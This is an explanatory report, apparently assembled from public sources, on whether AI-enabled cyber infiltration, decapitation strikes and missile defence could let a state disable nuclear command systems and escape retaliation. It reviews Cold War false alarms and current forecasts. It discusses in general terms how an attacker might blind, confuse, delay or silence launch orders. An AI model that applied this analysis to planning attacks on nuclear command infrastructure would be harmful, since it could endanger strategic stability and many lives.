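# Could AI-enabled infiltration or decapitation undermine nuclear deterrence?

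## What nuclear command and control does, and how it could be disabled

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an attack by credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if some of the weapons, and some means of telling the crews to fire them, would survive the attack. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) provides that means through the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. Since the early Cold War, planners have worried that an enemy might attack this system instead of the weapons. Artificial intelligence has renewed this worry because software that finds flaws in networks, sifts surveillance data or imitates a trusted colleague seems useful for such an attack. Analysts disagree about whether it would help enough to matter.

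### Deterrence and the second strike

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. In a joint interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that striking first is suicidal as long as each of two nuclear powers can absorb a strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. The ability to retaliate also limits what stronger countries can do short of nuclear war. Winter-Levy pointed out that the US economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything Moscow cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. A country that could reliably prevent Russian retaliation would escape that limit. Strategists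 call an attack meant to prevent any significant retaliation a disarming first strike.

The number of warheads a state owns is a poor guide to whether it can retaliate. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, US planners calculate the probability that a weapon arrives on target by multiplying the probabilities that it works, that it survives until launch, and that it gets through enemy defences. Suppose two states have weapons that work 90% of the time and get through defences 90% of the time. One has 1,000 warheads in places the enemy knows. If 5% survive a first strike, about 40 arrive on target. The other has 100 warheads, most of them at sea. If 80% survive, about 65 arrive. This is why Britain can rely on submarines alone, why Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks, and why the United States spreads its weapons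 across silos, submarines and bombers.

The formula takes for granted that somebody gives the order and that the crews receive it. Add that as a fourth factor and it behaves unlike the other three. Reliability and survival apply weapon by weapon, so they average out across an arsenal, whereas an order to retaliate goes to the whole force. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of stopping it. On average a tenth of the retaliation gets through, but the attacker never faces the average: nine times in ten nothing comes back, and one time in ten everything that survived does. (This overstates the point somewhat. Silos, bombers and submarines have separate links, and an order might reach some and not others.)

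Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before they launch, which is called a "splendid first strike" if it destroys them all. It can disable NC3, so that no order reaches the surviving weapons. Or it can build missile defences good enough to stop whatever is launched. The focus from here on is attacks on NC3, but the other two routes remain relevant because even partial success against NC3 makes both easier. Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack might only buy time, which the attacker could use to find submarines and mobile launchers. Missile defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but fail against a barrage, so an attacker with defences benefits even if the retaliation is only late and uncoordinated.

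### One launch decision, step by step

Outsiders can describe the American system in more detail than any other. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts over 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, land lines and radio receivers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates about the same number. Lalwani said "more than 150", so people evidently draw the boundary in different places. The services added these parts piecemeal over decades, but the basic design has hardly changed. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019), a former Pentagon official, considered the system essentially the same as the one that Carter (1985), a future secretary of defense, described in the *Scientific American* article *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*.

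Missile flight times limit how long a country has to respond to a nuclear attack. A land-based intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to travel between Russia or China and the United States. Carter estimated that a missile launched from a submarine just off the US coast would take about 10 minutes.

Satellites give the first warning, using infrared sensors to detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States then detect the missile in flight, 10 to 20 minutes after launch by Harvey's figures. The system deliberately uses two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, judges whether the data are valid and assesses whether North America is under attack.

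Leaders then confer. The Congressional Research Service describes an emergency conference that links the president with the secretary of defense and other advisers. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows an imagined Russian strike through the whole system, with calls that move from assessing the threat, to coordinating a response, to overseeing the transmission of orders. During the Cold War, according to Harvey, the president faced something close to a multiple-choice test: where the attack came from, how big it was, whether to leave Washington, and which of about four retaliatory options to pick.

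Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council document. The authority rests largely on policy tradition, backed by the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase containing the war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves their identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".

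The decision goes first to whoever can act on it. Harvey lists people ranging from the secretary of defense to the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command centre or the officer in charge aboard an airborne command post. Staff there turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it at once by several routes, including satellite links and ordinary radio. Submarines are harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals and surfacing would give their position away. Aircraft reach them with very-low-frequency transmissions from an antenna that trails for miles behind the plane.

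Crews check the launch order against sealed codes they already hold, and no one person can launch alone. Most weapons also have a coded lock. After launch, a president can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles.

If radar confirms a Russian launch 10 to 20 minutes into a 30-minute flight, a president who wants to launch the silo-based missiles before the warheads land has 10 to 20 minutes left for the conference, the decision, the message and the crews' checks. Launch on warning means retaliating when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, explains that the United States built the ability to respond under attack because it might lose most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president if it waited. Washington deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would respond that fast. It does not have to, because it has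 submarines at sea. Carter observed that these need neither quick communications nor reliable warning to do their job, and Harvey argues that they give a president a real option of riding out the attack and answering later.

### Always and never

A nuclear command system that can launch within minutes must be equally good at preventing unwanted launches. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without authority. They add a third demand, that civilians control these weapons more tightly than any others. Many measures that serve one demand make another harder to meet.

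Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning, for example, protects against false alarms but uses up minutes that a president may not have. Coded locks stop a rogue crew from launching, but they would also stop a loyal crew that never received the code. By contrast, pre-delegation (giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions) allows a launch even if the president is dead or communications are cut. But a commander with that authority would necessarily be able to make an unauthorised launch look legitimate to everyone further down the chain of command.

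An attacker can exploit the default, which is not to strike unless an order arrives. Carter described how US bombers would take off on warning, fly north to holding points over Canada and wait. If no message came, they would turn round and go home. This is obviously right as a safety measure, but it also means that while an attacker can block the message, the bombers are as harmless as if they had been shot down. Every safeguard on the "never" side creates a similar weakness, because it makes the weapons depend on a valid order from above, which an attacker can try to block.

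Governments can respond by loosening control, and they have done so at various times. An article in War on the Rocks describes nuclear-armed states as moving "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures". Delegative control spreads the authority to fire so that retaliation does not depend on a few people in the capital, while assertive control keeps it at the top. A state that comes to doubt its command system has a reason to delegate, but delegation carries risks. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, a vulnerable country's efforts to protect its arsenal could set off an arms race, or even an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

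### Decapitation, infiltration and what an attacker would want from them

Decapitation is an attack on a state's leaders or command posts, meant to prevent or delay retaliation. The word was common in the literature of the 1980s, most prominently in the title of John Steinbruner's article "Nuclear Decapitation" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1981–82). In 1985 Carter listed, among the more alarming claims in circulation, that the United States was a "paper tiger" because an enemy could decapitate its command structure. The fear was older than this literature, and Hays cites it as the reason the United States dug command centres into mountains in Pennsylvania and Colorado and had aircraft to take over if those centres were lost.

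Harvey thinks the hardest Cold War case was a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet submarine close to the east coast, followed immediately by an attack on the US missile silos. Warning time would have been close to zero, compared with 30 minutes for a mass launch from Russia. "We never adequately solved this problem," Harvey writes, and other countries can be expected to acquire the same ability. The two attacks only make sense together in this scenario, because killing US leaders could delay a launch order long enough for the attack on the silos to succeed.

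Covert infiltration means secretly placing people, software or devices inside or close to an opponent's command system. It can begin years before any war. Harvey's list of steps by which a future conflict might escalate towards a large nuclear strike starts with peacetime cyber surveillance and includes covert sabotage of critical installations. Decapitation is defined by its target and infiltration by its method, so one operation can be both, as when an infiltrator reveals a leader's location. Unlike a strike on a capital, an infiltration has to stay hidden until the attacker needs it. Winter-Levy noted that the longer someone keeps access to a network, the greater the chance of discovery, with possible retaliation to follow.

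Either method can serve four different aims, and much of the disagreement about AI turns on which of them a writer has in mind.

Blinding a state means stopping its sensors from reporting. This most endangers bombers and airborne command posts, which need warning to leave their bases before warheads arrive. Blinding is hard to do discreetly, and a government whose early-warning satellites all stopped reporting during a crisis might well conclude that an attack was beginning.

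Confusing a state means feeding it false or contradictory information. The closest evidence comes from accidents. A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack at NORAD, and Hays reports that both pushed nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. Carter was less alarmed by the 1980 case, in which the numbers changed erratically, the international situation was quiet and everyone involved agreed that war had not been close, but he thought that a less obvious malfunction at a tenser moment could be more troublesome. Both incidents made an imaginary attack look real, whereas someone planning a disarming strike would need a real attack to look like a malfunction for long enough to prevent a launch. A failed attempt could easily provoke one.

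Delaying attacks slow the system but leave it working. A modest delay could be decisive against silo-based missiles, because little of the 30 minutes is spare, but delay alone achieves almost nothing against submarines at sea.

Silencing is the most ambitious of the four. The order never arrives, either because nobody with the authority to give it is alive and in contact, or because every path to the forces has failed. It is the only one that could keep submarines from firing without anyone having to find them. According to Harvey, the United States aims for at least two survivable and physically distinct links between the president and the forces, so cutting one would not be enough. Submarines can also stay submerged for months at a time, and an attacker who had not sunk them would need to keep them out of contact throughout their patrol.

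## What human authorisation and the other safeguards were built to prevent

The people who designed most nuclear safeguards were worried about failures on their own side, such as an officer having a breakdown, an ally seizing a bomb, a forged message, or a computer reporting missiles that do not exist. The Department of Defense gives the US command system three jobs: make authorised use possible under any threat, prevent accidental or unauthorised access to weapons, and prevent theft and loss of control. The safeguards people usually cite as reassurance about AI come almost entirely from the last two.

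### The president's sole authority

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. The danger was that generals would treat the atomic bomb like any other munition and drop the next one as soon as it arrived. The exchange is the oldest item in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection about who controls US nuclear weapons.

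Today the president may consult the defence secretary, senior officers and even allies, but needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. Sole authority is a good safeguard against a general who wants to start a nuclear war, but not against a president who does. It also means that someone who misleads the president does not have to deceive a second decision-maker. In *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) reported on a workshop of fifty command-and-control specialists and called for urgent attention to whether one person should hold this power with so little consultation. They cited past near misses and anecdotes about leaders behaving irrationally.

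### Two people, and who they are

The two-person rule stops anyone from carrying out a critical nuclear act alone. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that then worked mostly for the US Air Force, helped draw attention to the danger with an October 1958 study of accidental and unauthorised detonation. He took seriously the possibility that a mentally disturbed airman might set off a bomb on purpose. In a launch bunker for the United States' silo-based Minuteman missiles, two officers hold separate keys, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. The same principle covers maintenance, so no technician is ever alone with a warhead.

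The two-person rule works because two people seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time. If one officer in 10,000 would try to launch without orders, and the Air Force pairs officers at random, about one crew in 100 million would have two such officers. This calculation fails when something gives both officers the same reason to act. A convincing false order reaches both of them, and if it would fool one, it would probably fool the other.

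Screening makes it less likely that a bad officer gets the job. Department of Defense policy allows only trained, cleared, experienced and demonstrably reliable people to perform nuclear duty. It covers guards and repair staff as well as operators, but the president goes through no such screening. Commanders and doctors keep watching for signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, and can take people off nuclear duty, though an officer who likes the job has reason to hide those signs. Because screening looks for instability and disloyalty, a commander learns little from it about how a stable, loyal officer will react to a false but believable message.

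### Locks on the weapons

Permissive action links, the coded locks on most US nuclear weapons, grew out of a custody problem in Europe. By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across NATO bases, some of them for allied forces to use, with only a handful of American guards between those forces and the weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that gets government records declassified, sums up the fears as "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further shipments until plans for the locks were under way.

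In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (6 June 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon already sent or due to go to NATO commands, for both US and allied forces. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had recommended such locks after inspecting NATO sites, but it worried about fitting them to every type of weapon before anyone had experience of using them. The first funding request was $23.3 million.

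A lock works quite well against a thief or a lone madman who tries to use a weapon, but it does not stop a thief from extracting the nuclear material, and it depends entirely on who holds the codes. For decades, US missile submarines went to sea without such locks so that a crew cut off from Washington could still fire. The navy relied instead on the number of people on board who would have to cooperate. Participants in the workshop that Hayes and colleagues describe recalled failed US attempts to share the technology with Moscow, both during and after the Cold War.

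### Proving that an order is real

Authentication codes are meant to prevent forged launch orders. Someone posing as the president would have to pass the code card check, and someone sending a fake message to the crews would have to match the crews' sealed codes.

The codes establish only who sent an order. A crew that receives a correctly coded message cannot check whether the attack it is responding to is real. The codes can also block a legitimate order if the president cannot produce them. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bill Clinton, wrote in a 2010 memoir that the president's codes had once been missing for months before the Pentagon found out.

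The remaining danger is an accident, such as a bomber crash or a fire. The main safeguards are weapon design, which aims to ensure that burning or dropping a warhead will not cause a nuclear explosion, and handling rules. Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for drafting rules of this kind.

| Danger | Main protection | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue or unstable officer | Two-person rule, screening, coded locks | Two sound officers who believe the same false thing |
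| Theft or seizure of a weapon | Guards, coded locks | The nuclear material; weapons without locks |
| Forged order | Authentication codes | A genuine order given for a bad reason |
| False alarm | Two kinds of sensor, conference calls, human judgement | False data that agree with each other |
| Accident | Weapon design, handling rules | Combinations of faults that nobody foresaw |
| Unfit or misinformed president | No formal check | Everything |

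### Hering's question and Blair's zeros

In 1973, during Richard Nixon's Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Hering was a helicopter rescue pilot retraining as a Minuteman launch officer. The official position was that a launch officer did not need to know. The Air Force took Hering off the course. A board later found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he had to leave the service.

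There is a case for that position. If every crew had to judge the president's state of mind, retaliation would depend on many private judgements made in a few minutes, and an enemy might hope that many crews would decide not to launch. But it doesn't answer the question, because codes and keys prove that the order is the president's and then all serve to carry it out.

Accounts differ on whether the military kept the locks on Minuteman missiles working as a safeguard. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on the locks until they had a feasibility report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of US launch procedures, wrote in 2004 that once the locks were in place, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, set the codes to eight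 zeros. Blair remembered a checklist that told crews to check that the dials still read zero, and he dated the end of the practice to 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

The public record doesn't settle whether Blair's account is correct. He had served in the bunkers, while the Air Force had the files but also a reason to be embarrassed. The motive he described is at least believable, since commanders who mainly feared being unable to fire would see a lock as one more thing that could go wrong in a war. The two-person rule and crew screening would have stayed in force either way.

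### Three false alarms

Locks and codes don't protect against false alarms. People do, by comparing one source with another, and they do this often. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, lists 1,544 routine conference calls in 1979 about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and 78 about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. Four times between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers on duty moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They had never moved up to the top level, which includes the president.

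On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC headquarters and the Pentagon showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979) passed on to the White House an explanation by the defence secretary, Harold Brown. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong, because they also received data straight from the sensors. The early-warning satellites and radars were working and showed no launches or missiles. By Brown's account, it took under six minutes to rule the attack false. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

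According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating a Soviet attack, which staff were using to test NORAD's computers, somehow got onto the live display. Newspapers had instead reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not got the money.

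Brown's account may make the incident seem more orderly than it was. He was reassuring a president, and according to another National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. Brown also wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown is probably the more reliable source on the alert level, since a false statement to the president about it would have been easy to catch.

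At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, a precaution it took even when the data were ambiguous. The display then cleared. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's display later showed 2,020 land-based missiles, six minutes after the first alarm, and that the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles after twelve minutes, followed by 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

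Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for their doubts: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things at the same moment. A 46-cent chip had failed. To test the line, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a dummy message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens took their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. Three days later, while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the false warning recurred and bomber crews started their engines again.

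Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked, but Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, is much less impressed. He reconstructed the June alarms from declassified records for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) and found that officers took 32 minutes to close an incident that NORAD had called false almost at once. They escalated to a threat assessment conference even though, by the senators' account, everyone already believed the data were wrong, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. Podvig thinks officers readily followed checklists over their own judgement and gave great weight to a screen of random numbers while the sensors showed nothing.

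Stanislav Petrov's decision is the most famous of the three and the worst documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported one US missile launch and then four more. He reported a malfunction. In later interviews he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov's job was to report an assessment to his superiors, and someone above him would still have had to decide whether to launch, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far in saying that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching.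 His doubt did keep a false warning from going up the chain as a real one, at a time when Soviet leaders thought the United States might be preparing a first strike.

### The night call to Brzezinski

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, came closer than anyone to taking a false warning to a president. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later became defence secretary, told the story in a 1996 memoir. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom rang back and said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

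The National Security Archive dated this alarm to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better. According to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the November alarm started at 8:50 a.m., whereas the June one began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington. Odom was certainly involved on the June night, because he wrote of the Pentagon's conference call that he had "monitored the call last night" and found it eerie. The figure of 2,200 also looks like a misremembering of the 200, 220 and 2,020 on the June displays.

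Two details count against dating the call to Brzezinski to June 1980. Gates blames an exercise tape, but the tape caused the November alarm. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, also reported to Carter on the June alarm without mentioning any call to himself. Gates's account may also mix in a third night. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the Pentagon rang Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 about a single missile that a radar had apparently detected off Oregon, an experience he called "chilling". But Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that morning that the Pentagon should technically have included Brzezinski in the call, so Brzezinski was evidently not on it. The call to Brzezinski most likely came on 3 June 1980, and Gates's account probably adds the tape from November. The details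 of the conversation rest on Gates's retelling of what Brzezinski told him.

### What the safeguards depend on

Each false alarm was exposed because someone could check it against a second source that the fault had not affected. In the two American cases, the satellites and radars gave correct readings throughout. Nobody was trying to make the sources agree, and whether an AI-assisted intruder could do so is a separate question. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism about the November 1979 alarm to low tension between Washington and Moscow. Sagan argued that the same faults could have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles that day.

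Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, assured the secretary of state that the NORAD computer was only a burglar alarm and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. That was formally right. But if Gates has the story even roughly right, Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president because of its warning, convinced that the United States had to hit back. A sane, loyal, properly screened person with the correct codes can still order a launch because the information is wrong. Podvig asks what would happen if the false display were an assessment written by a sophisticated AI instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer. The American promise of 2022 to keep a "human in the loop", which Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, quotes on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, concerns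 who decides and doesn't address whether that person's information is right.

False data can also do harm without starting a war. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the June errors so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one. Both concerns fall under the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma, which the locks, codes and keys do not help with. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation would not need to defeat these safeguards, only to interfere with genuine orders so that the orders fail the checks.

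Within days of the June alarms, Odom warned Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that any outside commission would soon discover how doubtful it was that the president and defence secretary would survive a Soviet strike on the command system. He wanted Carter to speed up programmes that would let the United States ride out even a very large attack and still respond under presidential control, at a time of its own choosing, instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning allowed.

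## The view that AI could make a disarming attack possible

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a strong version of the claim that AI could end nuclear deterrence. He thinks a country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, could probably take out an opponent's nuclear forces pre-emptively. Better sensors would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would get behind enemy lines to find, sabotage and "decapitate" the nuclear forces. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

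He believes this because AI could greatly speed up military research. If billions of automated researchers worked day and night, he argues, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate such a lead. The US-led coalition, which had roughly a 20 to 30 year technological advantage over a large and well-entrenched Iraqi army, lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

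The analogy is weaker than it seems, because the coalition could lose 31 tanks and still win. The same chapter mentions Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders intercepted. The remaining 1% is three missiles, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that superintelligence will do far better than 99%. It might, but then the claim depends on a forecast of how much advantage a lead in AI would give, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's look back at the 2024 forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on what governments would do.

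Few other writers had taken up the question directly, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute. Those who have describe two routes to a disarming attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems outright, or might simply speed up science and industry. The second route is easier to examine, because it's hard to argue for or against a weapon nobody has imagined yet.

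### Known technologies, made cheap

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has worked out the industrial version of this argument in the most detail. He presents it in a long essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, and a shorter article of June 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He considers AI systems that can do most programming and routine office work, run around the clock and share knowledge with one another. He argues that a state with a clear lead in such systems could build several expensive technologies at once that engineers already broadly understand. He does not assume superintelligence or claim that AI breaks deterrence directly.

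An attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale thinks money has been more of an obstacle to all this than physics. He mainly uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the financial disadvantage shifts to the side relying on its missiles for deterrence.

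On whether AI could make hardware ten times cheaper, he points out that aerospace is mostly office work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% pays for producing what they sell, including materials, technicians and some engineers.

If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they were. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that suppliers' prices also consist largely of engineering. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But star trackers are expensive because suppliers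 make so few of them. As a state builds more interceptors, it spreads the design costs over more units, and a larger share of each unit's price goes on metal, propellant and factory time. So AI probably saves least, per unit, on the things a disarming attack needs in bulk. In the long essay, Pimpale calls this cost reduction the central uncertainty for missile defence.

### Attacks that buy minutes

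Launching on warning is a sequence of steps, from detecting the attack to launching the missiles. Pimpale argues that delaying any one step is enough for an attack to catch many silo-based missiles on the ground. In his scheme, cyberattacks, disrupted communications, confusion about who is attacking, and strikes on leaders each add a few minutes to the total delay.

He says decapitation would not prevent retaliation, a goal he calls "unrealistic" because the United States, Russia and China all have arrangements for passing on launch authority. Killing the leaders would only force the victim to switch to a backup, and his estimates of how long that would take range from about ten minutes in one passage to more than thirty in another. It would also have a serious drawback for the attacker, because a government that had lost most of its missiles but few of its cities might prefer to negotiate,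 but could not surrender if its leaders were dead.

Pimpale rates suppressing launch on warning as the most achievable part of a disarming attack and the least dependent on AI, because fast-arriving missiles already exist. Cyberattack is the exception, since it depends almost entirely on software and intelligence. He also thinks it is the hardest part to guarantee, and a defender who caught an intruder probing the system might raise its alert level. In the shorter article, he considers it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but he cites the flaws that Anthropic's AI model Mythos found in software as a sign that an attacker might confuse or delay them.

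Even in the most detailed case for a disarming attack, infiltration and decapitation have a supporting part. The attacker must also gain, at about the same time, the ability to find most of the submarines and dispersed launchers and the ability to shoot down the few dozen missiles that would still be launched. Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable. By his count, the United States has 44 interceptors for this job, each with a 55% chance of success, and he imagines thousands more on the ground and around 100,000 in orbit.

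### The race between measure and countermeasure

Defenders would respond, but Pimpale thinks the country leading in AI would usually stay ahead because its AI would design an answer to each countermeasure faster than the defender could build the countermeasure. He estimates that even with very advanced AI, a new submarine would take five to seven years at best, while surveillance satellites might take one or two. By these estimates, a country that learned its submarines were visible would have to rely on them for several years before it could replace them.

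*International security*, a paper that OpenAI hosts on its website, contains a similar thought experiment. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, and the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers had to anticipate at the end of its life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but submarines do last for decades, and their designers have to guess what they'll face.

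Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and estimates that the "breakout" would come two to five years after a state gains a sufficient lead. The two-year figure conflicts with his own estimate that the missile defence, which makes the scheme viable, would take three to five years to build.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. Pimpale thinks an attack is most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. But nobody can hide the construction of a vast missile defence, and a rival who watched it being built for three years would have good reason to disperse its launchers and send more submarines out. Pimpale acknowledges that missile defence suits an open build-up better than a covert one, and suggests that a state which had openly achieved superiority might not need to attack, because its rival could give in.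 That is a different prediction from a successful disarming attack, though, and it depends on the rival believing that its deterrent no longer works. He also names coordination as by far the biggest uncertainty in suppressing launch on warning, since preparations would run for months across several armed services and a single leak could alert the victim.

### Deterrence as a way of buying time

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts from similar premises but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that new weapons never overturned deterrence during the Cold War because they arrived slowly, which gave each side time to adjust. Had the United States acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify. If AI compresses decades of weapons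 research, that time to adjust could disappear.

Even so, the author doubts that a decapitating strike would be enough. Command systems have so many backup people and channels that mass assassinations down the line of succession, together with the loss of internet infrastructure, would still not stop the order. More realistically, they would suppress decision-making for minutes or hours. This is close to Pimpale's view, although hours would help an attacker much more than ten minutes.

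The two writers differ more on missile defence. According to the essay, reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because they circle the earth and only a few are ever in the right place. At that rate Pimpale's 100,000 could handle about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of the faster-burning missiles that a major power has. He would say that the missiles that survived a first strike would launch at different times and from scattered places, which does help the defence because the same interceptors could be over different places at different times. But a country under attack that knew about the constellation would have a reason to group its surviving missiles. Interceptors also can't stop a nuclear weapon that arrives by some other means.

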